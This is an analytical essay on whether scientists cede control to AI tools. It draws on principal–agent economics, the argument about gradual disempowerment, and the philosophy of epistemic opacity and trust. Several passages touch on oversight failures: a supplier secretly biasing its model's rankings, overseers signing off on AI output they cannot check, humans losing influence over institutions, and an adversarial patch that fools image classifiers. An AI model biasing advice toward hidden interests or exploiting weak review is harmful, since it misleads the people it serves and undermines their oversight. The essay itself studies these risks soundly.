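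She is slightly better off than before, because the machine often succeeds where she would have found nothing. Whether she gains depends on $\alpha$, and the two situations are equally good when $0.6 + 0.2\alpha = 0.1 + 0.855\alpha$, which gives $\alpha \approx 0.76$. If the machine's choice suits her only 70% of the time, her expected benefit falls from 0.74 to about 0.70.

These figures leave out the cost of effort, which the full model includes. If we assume for simplicity that this cost is $E^2/2$, her earlier effort costs 0.18 and her later effort only 0.005. Her net benefit therefore rises from 0.58 to 0.78, and the value of $\alpha$ at which she breaks even drops to about 0.5. A scientist who takes her own effort into account can thus have good reason to rely on a machine whose choices suit her only slightly more than half the time.

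One can also calculate how much she would investigate if she weighed the costs correctly. She should continue until a little more effort costs as much as it gains her:

$$(1-\alpha e)B = g'(E)$$

The left side shrinks as the machine gets better or its choices suit her more. If the cost of effort stays the same, her best $E$ falls from 0.6 to 0.24. At 0.24, the machine's advice would decide about 72% of cases, so she would give up most of her real authority without making a mistake. A further drop to 0.1 would need another cause, such as lost skill or lack of time. That drop would reduce her net benefit only from 0.79 to 0.78, so she might never notice it.

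Supervising more machines makes this worse. If she oversees ten such machines and her cost depends on her total effort, her best $E$ for each falls to 0.024, and she relies on the machines' advice in about 93% of cases. Urgency has a similar effect in Aghion and Tirole's model, because time spent investigating delays the project. They remark that outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only when it arrives. Referees who receive a finished thousand-page proof are in much the same position.

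A superior can also let the subordinate begin without approval and stop him later, at some loss to herself. She will then step in only when she would lose more by letting him continue. People often use AI agents this way, and an agent's work becomes harder to undo as other work builds on it.

### What the example takes for granted

None of this requires the machine to have aims of its own. A human subordinate may prefer a project that helps his career, while a machine's choice may be unsuitable because its training data were poor or because its supplier trained it to favour something else. If a supplier adjusted its model to give slightly higher rankings to molecules that a sister company could sell, the supplier would have the real authority whenever scientists accepted the advice.

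Human subordinates work harder when their superiors interfere less. This is Aghion and Tirole's main reason for giving subordinates formal authority, and it leads them to conclude that a well-run firm gives its managers somewhat too many people to supervise. An AI system doesn't work less hard when someone overrules it, so most of the case for giving up the right to refuse its proposals disappears, apart from the time saved by not having to approve them.

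The calculation assumes that an unsuitable molecule is worth nothing to the scientist, so accepting the machine's advice is no worse than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge in a footnote that their result depends on an assumption of this kind. If an unsuitable choice instead loses as much as a suitable one gains, the machine's advice is worth $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ on average, and the scientist's expected benefit before effort costs falls from 0.72 to 0.61. If a bad choice would lose more than four times as much as a good one gains, she should refuse any advice she can't assess. Refusing therefore makes much more sense when a machine proposes changes to a virus than when it picks the colours of a graph.

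She also has to know how well the machine's choices suit her, and one way to find out is to compare them with her own. She can do this only when both of them find a molecule, which happens in about 30 of 100 cases at first and later in only nine or ten. If 24 of 30 choices match, the true rate of agreement is probably between 63% and 91%. If eight of ten match, it could be anywhere from 49% to 94%, so she can hardly tell whether she has gained or lost by relying on the machine. Laboratory tests can make up for this when they quickly show whether a molecule works. They help less when the choice is between two research questions, because nobody finds out what the rejected question would have yielded.

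### Institutions that stop needing people

A scientist's influence also depends on the institutions around her. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people to work, pay taxes and staff the police and the army, so they can't neglect people indefinitely. This need may matter more than deliberate steering, although it is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

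AI could remove the need for people by doing their work. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive this, since a company that supervises its AI closely may lose to one that doesn't. People would also be less able to steer institutions deliberately, because a strike achieves little when nobody needs the strikers' work. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. The problem can also spread, as when a company that grew rich by replacing its staff lobbies for laws that help it replace more. Eventually people would be unable to command resources or influence what happens, perhaps permanently. This could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system followed its instructions.

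Their main precedent is the rentier state, which gets its income from sources such as oil instead of taxing its citizens and tends to be less responsive to them. The comparison supports the idea that being needed gives people influence. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that people build while the state depends on them can survive after that dependence ends.

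Kulveit and colleagues say that similar arguments could be made about research, but they focus on the economy, culture and the state. An argument about research might draw on the history of physics. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) recounts that after the Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb, American government and business spent heavily on sciences with military potential. Because the government needed physicists, it funded them and listened to them. A government that could get the same results from machines would have less reason to fund physics departments or listen to the people in them.

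Companies are in a similar position. An AI company has to take notice when researchers it can't replace threaten to resign, and this is one of the few ways employees can influence how it develops AI. The threat matters less if AI leads most of the research. Students who expect this may also choose other careers. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. People stop acquiring a skill because they expect AI to replace it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more necessary.

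Three papers from 2026 build on or examine the argument. One of them, *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment*, describes a chain that starts when institutions come to see human deliberation as an expensive delay. They delegate more, people's abilities decline, people can no longer contest decisions, and the situation becomes irreversible. Any of these links could fail. For example, experienced doctors in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial showed no measurable decline after using AI. If each of the four links had an 80% chance of holding if the previous one held, the whole chain would have a 41% chance.

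*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that individually reasonable decisions to delegate can together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions, though dependence doesn't have to lead there. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), deferring to an AI system is not in itself a problem, but it becomes one if it distorts someone's picture of reality or leads them to value judgments that aren't really their own. By that standard, it isn't a problem for a biologist to accept a correct protein structure from AlphaFold.

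### Whether people would push back

Jedlička objects that in such scenarios each effect worsens the next and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies interpret what is happening to them and fight about it. He borrows an image from a history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. People's expectations also affect what happens. A healthy bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and people who expect AI to make them powerless may organise long before it does.

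Emerson's theory supports this, since it predicts that weaker parties will look for alternatives and form coalitions. Mathematicians organised in 2026, when thousands signed the Leiden Declaration. But the independent group that later discussed OpenAI's results with the company has no power over the company's decisions.

Jedlička is right that the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe has too little conflict, but they don't simply assume that nobody will resist. They consider whether institutions could keep one another in check, and reply that solving a problem in one area can create a problem in another. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it protects people from poverty but leaves them dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

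Whether the resistance works may depend on its timing, because a coalition has power over a company only if the company needs something from its members. In February 2026, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led hardly any of the company's AI research. If Anthropic's researchers had stopped work then, most of that research would have stopped too. By August, Claude led about a quarter of it, and the researchers' position was already somewhat weaker, although the work they still led may have been the hardest to replace.

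### Whether scientists would become overseers

Kulveit and colleagues' argument would fail much earlier if institutions kept needing people for other work. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect control to remain mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of people's jobs to consist of controlling AI. They call this the median outcome and don't give it a probability. In a set of slides, Narayanan predicts that most tasks will be about specifying what AI should do and controlling it. He compares this with the industrial revolution, which also redefined almost all work. He also mentions radiologists and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks that AI can take over one by one.

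*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* questions the comparison between AI and earlier technologies. When machines replaced muscles, people moved to work that used their brains, and it isn't obvious what work they would move to if machines replaced brains too. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens adds that AI's effects could arrive gradually and still differ in kind from those of earlier technologies.

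The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of AI. As a forum version of *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their division of labour doesn't apply to superintelligent AI, a concept they consider incoherent as usually described. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires machines that are better value than people at almost everything, though not superintelligence. Those machines would have to be better value at supervising other machines too, or people could still make a living doing it.

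*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that human work may shift to "meta-scientific tasks" as AI takes over routine analysis and the generation of hypotheses. People would define problems, set constraints and oversee the systems. The paper comes from Google DeepMind, which builds such systems and has an interest in people welcoming them.

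One reason AI can't quickly take over everything is that testing ideas won't become almost free, even if producing them does. Bringing a new drug to market costs about $2.6 billion by one estimate, and clinical trials need human volunteers. Mathematics doesn't have this limit, because a computer can check a formal proof.

The need for volunteers doesn't guarantee that people will choose what to test. Under Tomašev and colleagues' proposal, AI agents and human researchers would negotiate and trade for laboratory time, money and data. A university that let its agents do the bargaining would delegate part of the decision about which experiments to run. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that market forces or national security policy, left to themselves, would concentrate the benefits in a few rich companies and powerful states. These would be the stronger parties in Emerson's model.

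Even if everyone found work as an overseer, they wouldn't necessarily be in control. Tomašev and colleagues concede that more output needs more human experts, and that people tend to accept what a machine proposes. Suppose a laboratory produces 200 results a year and has five experts who can each review 40. They can check everything. If AI agents raise the output to 2,000, the experts can either check a tenth of the results properly or spend a tenth of the time on each. In the second case, they still sign off on every result but have hardly any real authority.

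The experts can estimate the overall error rate by properly checking a tenth of the results, provided they choose them at random. If 10 of the 200 they check are wrong, about 5% of all the results are probably wrong, and they can decide whether that is acceptable. They keep control over the general quality of the work, but most individual errors will get through. Tomašev and colleagues also want software to settle minor cases automatically, which would save time as long as somebody checks how the software decides what is minor.

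A laboratory that skips the reviews can still publish sooner than one that does them, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of competition. Journals and funders could remove much of the advantage by refusing unreviewed results, but they would have to act together and have a way to tell whether someone had reviewed the results or only signed off on them.

### How the models' answers differ

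In all three models, people can keep a formal right after losing the influence they expect it to give them. The laboratory is free to leave its supplier, the scientist to refuse advice, and the citizen to vote, but using the right may be too expensive or change nothing. Relying on a machine is not in itself a loss of control in any of the models, but they differ in what would help.

| Change | Supplier's power (Emerson) | Machine's real authority (Aghion and Tirole) | Institutions' need for scientists (Kulveit and colleagues) |
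|---|---|---|---|
| More interchangeable AI models | Falls | Stays about the same | Probably falls, as AI work gets cheaper |
| Cheaper checking | Stays about the same | Falls | Falls if programs do the checking |
| Laboratories bargain as a group | Falls | Stays about the same | Stays about the same |

Competition between AI companies protects scientists from any one supplier, but it could also make scientists easier to replace. A program that checks results helps people reject bad advice, but it also means institutions need fewer people to do this.

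In Emerson's model, whether scientists hand over control depends on whether they have alternatives, which is fairly easy to find out by checking what else is for sale and what switching would cost. In Aghion and Tirole's model, it depends on how well the machine's choices suit the scientist and how much harm a bad choice does. She can estimate both, but this gets harder the less she investigates for herself. In the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, it depends on whether AI replaces scientists or makes their remaining work more valuable. This is a question about the elasticity of substitution between AI and scientists, and existing estimates can't settle it even for AI research.

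A safeguard against one risk may not protect against another. A mathematician who runs an open-weight model on her own computer and checks its proofs in Lean is at little risk from a supplier or an invalid step in a proof. Neither precaution would protect her job if her university decided it no longer needed mathematicians.

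## Philosophical arguments over whether dependence gives up control

People who think that scientists are handing over control to their tools usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. To control a tool, people must be able to refuse it.
2. People who depend on a tool can't refuse it, because that would cost them too much.
3. So people who depend on a tool don't control it.
4. So the tool, or whoever owns it, controls them.

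Each step sounds plausible, and each fails in some ordinary cases.

### Where the argument goes wrong

People can control a tool they couldn't give up, as long as they can direct it and reject what it gets wrong. A pilot halfway across the Atlantic can't do without her aeroplane, but she still controls it because she can steer it. She would lose control if someone on the ground could override her, or if her instruments were wrong and she had no way of noticing. Refusing a tool can mean giving it up altogether, exchanging it for another, or rejecting one of its results. A biologist who couldn't work without AlphaFold can still reject a prediction that contradicts her measurements.

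A defender of the argument can reply that being unable to leave is bad enough by itself, as the Romans thought it was for a slave with a kind master. But this reply works only when someone is in the position of the master, as a company that rents out a model is. It doesn't apply to a program on the scientist's own computer that nobody can take away.

The inference from "too costly" to "can't" is also doubtful. Suppose that giving up a rented model would set a laboratory back three months. The laboratory will accept new terms from the supplier that would set it back one month, but it will leave if they would set it back six. The supplier can therefore impose a lot on the laboratory, but not anything it likes. Leaving becomes effectively impossible only when the laboratory would lose nearly everything by doing so, which is most likely when it has to leave at once. With a year to prepare, it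 might be able to switch to another model with two weeks' work.

Improving a tool also increases what its user would lose by giving it up. An astronomer who makes her telescope twice as sharp has more to lose by giving it up, but she can still point it wherever she likes. If having more to lose meant having less control, she would have less control over the better telescope, which is absurd.

The last step assumes that whatever control one person loses, another must gain. A driver who skids on ice loses control of the car, but nobody gains it. Similarly, if a model has learned a mistake that nobody can detect, scientists lose some control over their results and the supplier gains none, because it doesn't know about the mistake either. This matters when choosing a remedy, because a second supplier protects scientists from the first one's demands but not from a mistake that both companies'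 models share.

Biologists seem to have minded losing control to a company more than not seeing how a result was produced. *Scientific slop* points out that they adopted AlphaFold without any ethics panel asking whether protein-structure prediction should remain a human task. They protested when restricted access to AlphaFold 3 threatened their ability to reproduce results. This suggests that they distinguished delegating a task from giving a company power over it, though it doesn't prove that they were right to be relaxed about the first version.

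Dependence threatens control mainly when there is also another problem, such as an owner who can withdraw the tool or a process that nobody can check. Philosophers of science have argued mostly about whether people can check the process.

### Humphreys on opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued in the 2000s that computers had already exceeded people's ability to follow them. A process is epistemically opaque to someone who doesn't know everything about it that is relevant to whether its result is right. She can often fix this by studying the process or asking a colleague. Humphreys called a process *essentially* opaque to her if she could never know all of this because of the kind of being she is.

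The largest scientific computers have performed more than $10^{15}$ operations a second since 2008. A person checking one operation every second, without sleeping, would need about 32 million years to check one second of such a computer's work. A million people sharing the job would need about 32 years. Boge and Paul Grünke added a third level, fundamental opacity, for processes that no one at all can know completely.

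How much of science is opaque in this sense depends on which details count as relevant to the result. A meteorologist who wants to know why a forecast went wrong may need to know how the program represents clouds, which someone wrote down and she can read, but she doesn't need to follow each multiplication. If only details like the representation of clouds count as relevant, many simulations are far less opaque than one would expect from the number of operations they perform.

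This defence works less well for deep learning, because nobody writes down what the model should represent. Humphreys pointed out that people build the hardware and choose the general design, but the computer constructs the internal representations. A symbol in an ordinary scientific equation might stand for temperature or pressure, but in a deep network many units together represent one feature, and each unit helps represent many features. In Ratti's example from psychiatry, a psychiatrist can tell programmers to measure the thickness of the cortex in brain scans, and can then explain why the model uses it. If the model constructs its own features, they may not correspond to anything psychiatrists have a word for.

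Humphreys distinguished a *hybrid* scenario, in which people and computers do science together, from an *automated* one, in which computers do all of it. In the hybrid scenario, scientists translate the relevant parts of the computer's work into their own terms, and can then judge and correct it. Fully automated science would not need this translation. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* describes current AI agents as assistants with some autonomy, which still belongs to the hybrid scenario. But Humphreys thought that computers were already pushing people "away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise", displacing human reasoning as telescopes and microscopes had displaced the human eye. If scientists can't translate what a deep network does, they can't correct it on their own terms, even while they work alongside it.

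Koskinen describes a failure in image classifiers. Researchers designed a small, round, brightly coloured patch that anyone can print out and put next to an object. Classifiers then report that the picture shows a toaster, whatever the object is. It isn't entirely clear why the patch works so well, and nobody could have predicted the failure by reading the programs. Although the researchers couldn't follow the calculation, they discovered the weakness by testing the classifiers, and developers can now take it into account.

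### Ratti's case that people keep partial control

Ratti thinks Humphreys was too pessimistic. Ratti's two conditions for control are tracking (the tool meets scientists' standards) and tracing (someone can explain how the tool reached its result). Both come in degrees, so he can say that scientists have lost some control without saying they have lost all of it.

He argues that opacity reduces control only for certain goals, such as explaining cancer, and not for others, such as classifying tumours. He also argues that Humphreys focused too much on what happens inside the model. People still define the problem, collect the data and decide what counts as good performance, and these choices shape the tool however opaque it is.

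One of Ratti's examples is a common score for classifiers. *Precision* is the share of the flagged images that really show a tumour, and *recall* is the share of the tumours that the program flags. The score combines them:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\beta^2\times\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Someone has to choose $\beta$, which sets how much recall matters compared with precision. Suppose two programs examine the same images, which contain 100 tumours.

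| | Tumours found | False alarms | Score, $\beta=0.5$ | Score, $\beta=1$ | Score, $\beta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 60 | 7 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Program B | 90 | 60 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

A hospital that considers a missed tumour much worse than a needless biopsy should set $\beta$ to 2 and buy program B. The doctors can make this choice, and defend it to patients, without knowing how either program recognises a tumour.

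The example supports Ratti as long as the scientists who use a tool also make such choices. When a laboratory rents a language model, the supplier has already chosen the training data and decided which answers to reward. People still control those choices, but the scientists who depend on the model do not. An AI agent that designs and scores its own classifiers would take over even more of the choices that Ratti's argument relies on.

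Tracking also has a difficulty, which Ratti partly acknowledges. He argues that tools impose norms on their users, because a tool works properly only if people behave in ways that suit it. Once the cancer biologists come to want classifications instead of mechanisms, the tool meets their standards, and by the tracking condition they have more control. But this may be only because they stopped asking for what the tool couldn't provide. To rule this out, one would have to judge the tool by the goals the biologists had before adopting it, or ask whether they can defend their new goals without mentioning what the tool is good at. Ratti adds that all scientific methods probably influence their users in this way, so the problem didn't begin with AI.

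### Trusting what one cannot check

Scientists relied on processes they couldn't follow long before deep learning, because they relied on one another. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a 99-author physics paper on short-lived particles. Physicists and technicians had spent about 50 person-years building and improving the equipment, and physicists spent perhaps another 50 collecting data. Five groups then went through more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the right kind. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues had arrived at a particular number. All 99 were experimenters, so none could have revised the theory if the results had required it, and most theorists couldn't have run the experiment.

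Hardwig concludes that a person can rationally believe something without having any evidence for it, if she has good reasons to think someone else does. It can even be irrational for her to insist on judging for herself, because a quick inquiry by an amateur is more likely to go wrong than a long one by an expert. Either people can know things without possessing the evidence, or the knowledge belongs to the community and to none of its members.

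Hardwig doesn't think that a person who relies on experts gives up all her independence. She could learn enough to stop relying on almost any one of them, though not on all of them at once, so she keeps control over where she thinks for herself. A scientist could treat her software the same way, by learning to check the parts her conclusions depend on most and trusting the rest.

Hardwig's argument requires a chain of people who trust one another to end with somebody who has the evidence, a condition that AI may not meet. He also allows an outsider to reject an expert's view if the expert is biased, lying or covering up for colleagues. Other experts can usually expose such a person by examining his arguments. If the "expert" is an opaque model, even the people who built it are outsiders who can't examine its reasoning this way.

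Koskinen thinks that essentially opaque models break the chain of trust between scientists. Scientists may rely on instruments they don't understand because they can trust the people who do, and those people can answer for the instrument. No one can answer for an essentially opaque model in the same way, because no one fully understands it. Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, replies that scientists can rely on a model no one understands if compelling tests show that it is reliable for a particular purpose and trustworthy researchers have carried out those tests properly. His example is AlphaFold 2. On his account, the chain of trust ends with someone who has evidence that the model is usually right, rather than evidence for each prediction.

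Other philosophers have reached similar conclusions. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that a reliable procedure can justify a result even if nobody can see how it works. According to Koskinen, Durán's earlier work with Nico Formanek lists the kinds of evidence that can establish such reliability, including validation, the program's record of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Zakharova argues that AlphaFold's predictions can be scientific knowledge even though no individual understands how it produces them, provided that they have a proper place in the scientific community's work. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, answers Koskinen more directly. He thinks that developers can be held responsible for opaque systems, as drug companies are for drugs whose mechanism nobody knows. He also points out that science done entirely by people reaches uncertain conclusions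 too.

The argument from reliability is convincing for AlphaFold 2, which passed tests with secret answers. It is weaker where tests are few or new cases differ from the tested ones. If a model gives the right answer in all of 300 tests, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 errors in a million predictions. Even that limit holds only if the new cases resemble the 300, and scientists often want a model for cases unlike any already solved. They can reduce the risk by using the model only to suggest ideas. Duede, whom Koskinen cites with approval, argues that opacity does no harm when scientists use a model to generate a hypothesis and then establish it by other means.

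Ortmann's argument also concerns what scientists are justified in believing, not who decides what they study. Even a perfectly reliable model could belong to a company that lets scientists use it only to study profitable diseases.

### Tools as parts of the thinker

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that some tools are part of their user's mind. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. The notebook serves him as memory serves other people, so Clark and Chalmers count it as part of his mind. If a scientist's computer is part of her mind in the same way, she gives up no more control by using it than by using her memory.

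Clark and Chalmers set conditions for counting a tool as part of someone's mind, one of which is that the person more or less automatically accepts what it provides. Koskinen observes that computer scientists don't treat opaque AI this way, since they keep testing it for mistakes. This creates a dilemma for anyone who argues that scientists remain in control because their tools are part of their minds. A model probably isn't part of a scientist's mind while she checks what it produces. It may become part of her mind if she accepts everything it produces, but then she is no longer checking it for mistakes.

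Clark replies that people don't monitor their own memories either. That is true in everyday life, but science is stricter. Koskinen notes that historians question recollections before accepting them as evidence, because they know how memory fails. Scientists have to justify their claims publicly, without relying on what happened in anyone's head. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard accept that minds can extend into tools, but require the person to be able to respond if something goes wrong. Ronald Giere thought that the Hubble telescope and its staff formed a system that produces knowledge, but that only the people in it were agents who could take responsibility.

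Even if a rented language model were part of a scientist's mind, this would hardly show that she had kept control. Otto owns his notebook and wrote the entries himself, whereas the scientist never examined most of what the model learned. The supplier can also change the model overnight, so if the model is part of her mind, the supplier can alter her mind without asking her. The idea of the extended mind better describes tools that people own and know well, such as pen and paper or a program that a physicist has written and used for years.

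### A test for what to delegate

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why. They think people should use its answers, but that if science consisted only of asking the oracle, nobody could explain why a vaccine works or carry on if the oracle disappeared. They conclude that one indispensable aim of science is for people to understand the world, as a community and across generations, in the service of human ends.

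Their argument doesn't rely on AI making mistakes. They assume that it is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, and ask what people should still do themselves. Their answer is a test with two parts:

- **Human understanding:** people may delegate a task only if researchers, as a community, can still make sense of the results without the AI, defend and challenge them, and keep the skills that this takes.
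- **Human direction:** accountable people must still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

Understanding here includes being able to explain a claim, challenge it, reject it if necessary, and carry on without becoming wholly dependent on one AI system. The people in the community must understand everything between them, though no single person needs to. Direction belongs partly to the public and its institutions, which set priorities, and partly to researchers, who choose hypotheses and methods.

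Heidari and Mohseni apply the test to each phase of research. The results are defaults that a field can adapt.

| Phase | What AI may do | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Suggest candidates | A named researcher chooses and gives reasons |
| Choosing a method | Suggest and criticise methods | Researchers understand a method before they adopt it |
| Carrying it out | Routine parts, such as screening papers for a review | Parts that produce the understanding, such as an ethnographer's contact with the people she studies |
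| Checking | Most of the work | Understanding of any correction that changes a result |
| Interpreting | Offer alternative readings | The final judgement |
| Peer review | Check statistics, code and references | A reviewer evaluates the central argument |

Until they are competent, beginners should do the tasks that build skill without using AI. Nobody can see whether an established researcher formed her own view before consulting a model, so Heidari and Mohseni propose checking whether she can defend her work without the model in talks, examinations and replies to reviewers.

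They also separate *verified* findings, which the community has checked by accepted methods, from *understood* ones, which people can also explain, defend and contest. A machine-written proof that passes a proof checker is verified but may not be understood. Papers should label findings that are verified but not understood, and state when an argument relies on one. Funders should pay people to explain these findings, starting with those that would do the most harm if they failed or that many other findings depend on. The gap between verified and understood findings would roughly indicate how much a field depends on AI.

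### Why ordinary trust may not be a precedent

Heidari and Mohseni accept that scientists have always trusted one another, but they don't think this justifies trusting AI in the same way. In Hardwig's physics experiment, somebody understood each part of the work and could answer questions about it, whereas AI may produce a result that nobody in the scientific community understands. Heidari and Mohseni agree with Ortmann that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but they think science should also aim at understanding. Further tests of AlphaFold won't resolve this disagreement, because it is about the purpose of science.

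Another objection is that scientists have often forgotten how their own methods work. Most physicists couldn't work out the theory behind their equipment from scratch, and most people who use statistics programs couldn't do the calculations on paper. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when individuals forgot such things, specialists, toolmakers or others usually still knew them. Earlier tools also took over particular steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can judge them too. Heidari and Mohseni contrast the proof of the four-colour theorem, where people designed the strategy and understood the checking program, with AI-made proofs that may contain no strategy people understand.

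The reply identifies a real difference, but how much it matters depends on whether scientists keep judging the results themselves. If they do, AI resembles the earlier tools. If they let AI do the judging too, nobody may notice when it goes wrong, even in a field where a few specialists still know the old methods.

Heidari and Mohseni also ask why the community that understands has to be human, since AI systems can explain and criticise claims too. They answer that understanding serves human ends only if people have it. Someone who thinks science aims at knowledge, whoever or whatever has it, will see this as assuming the conclusion. That critic might still accept their practical argument that people who understand a system can notice when it fails. Heidari and Mohseni concede that this argument would be weaker if the aims and reliability of AI could be independently confirmed.

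Heidari and Mohseni argue that people should direct research even if an AI system could predict exactly which research the public would want. They compare this to predicting an election with certainty. The prediction wouldn't replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from people deliberating and voting. The comparison is persuasive for large public decisions, such as how much to spend on cancer research. It is less persuasive for a laboratory's choice between two similar experiments, and they accept that people can delegate many such choices.

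Their own paper shows how hard it can be to say who directed a piece of work. Heidari discloses that she wrote the thesis, outline and first draft without AI. Claude later recommended building the framework on a single principle, and she decided to do so. The wording of the two-part test also came from Claude, with minor changes. By the paper's standard she directed the work, because she can defend it and could have rejected the suggestions. Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026), in *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, worry about cases that look similar from outside, in which researchers merely select from what AI produces. Such researchers would remain responsible for the work but lose intellectual ownership of it. Questioning both kinds of researcher in person might reveal the difference, but reading their papers probably wouldn't.

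### Controlling nature without understanding it

People can have less control over science without having less control over the world. According to Heidari and Mohseni, James Evans and Eamon Duede observe in *After Science* (2025) that AI is letting people control nature faster than they come to understand it. A doctor with an effective but unexplained drug can control a disease, but she may not know when the drug will stop working or which patients it will harm. So scientists could gain power over nature while losing the ability to correct the methods that give them this power.

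In *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research* (2024), Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warn that AI tools can make scientists believe they understand more than they do. A researcher may mistake a model's accurate predictions for her own understanding of the subject. She may think she is exploring every reasonable hypothesis when she is exploring only those her tools can test. She may also think a tool is objective when it reflects the point of view of the people who made it or supplied its data. Messeri and Crockett add that if the same methods come to dominate a field, fewer people will be left who approach its questions differently and could point out these mistakes.

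This is a problem for the labels proposed by Heidari and Mohseni, who expect other scientists to catch false claims that a result is understood. That should work against an author who is bluffing, but it may not if she sincerely believes she understands the result and the reviewers learned the subject from the same model. A better check would be to ask her to predict what happens in a new case before anyone consults the model. Someone who has only memorised the model's explanation should do worse at this than someone who understands the result.

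### Whether slower science costs lives

The strongest objection to keeping people in charge is that patients could die while scientists try to understand a cure, and it is hard to imagine telling a patient to wait for that. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, so delaying a complete cure by a month to understand it could result in about 50,000 deaths. Salatino and colleagues, who describe their list of risks as intentionally exaggerated, ask whether people would give up their role in science for a cancer cure that passed animal and human tests but that nobody could explain.

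Heidari and Mohseni wouldn't make her wait, because their test governs which findings count as understood, not which treatments doctors may use. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete explanation of how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without one. Patients could likewise receive a treatment that AI finds once clinical trials show that it works, while researchers try to explain it. The trials let people reject a bad treatment even if they can't follow how the AI found it.

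They also argue that when people use something nobody understands, they lose some of their ability to foresee and correct the consequences. For the extreme case, they cite the argument about gradual disempowerment and maintain that humanity can survive only if it is able to rebuild or replace the systems it depends on.

For emergencies, they propose an urgent-need track, in which AI could carry out and interpret research without people understanding it along the way. The stakes would have to be exceptional, and the people affected or their representatives would have to agree democratically. Researchers would disclose what they had done, and explaining the results would then take priority. People would still decide what the research was for.

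It isn't clear how exceptional the stakes would have to be. Cancer kills nearly ten million people a year, so most cancer research could be considered urgent. If all of it qualified, the exception would cover a large part of medicine. But people could die during the debate if each project needed its own democratic decision. Representatives could avoid some of this delay by agreeing in advance on the kinds of research that qualify.

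The objection is also harder to answer when it is about money. Suppose a medical funder could find ten new treatments, but spends a tenth of its budget explaining old ones and finds only nine. To justify that spending, the explanations would have to do as much good as the missing treatment. Sometimes they would, for instance by showing which patients a drug will harm or how to design a better one, but nobody can promise this for every drug. Heidari and Mohseni admit that their replies don't remove this cost, and they rely on the value of understanding to justify paying it. A funder who cares only about saving lives would have to compare the likely benefits case by case, and would probably leave some treatments unexplained.

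Saving lives is a good reason to use some results before anyone understands them. It is a much weaker reason to let an AI system or its owner decide which diseases to study, since a panel of doctors and patients can make that decision in far less time than it takes to test a drug. It hardly applies to pure mathematics, since few people will die if a proof arrives a year later.
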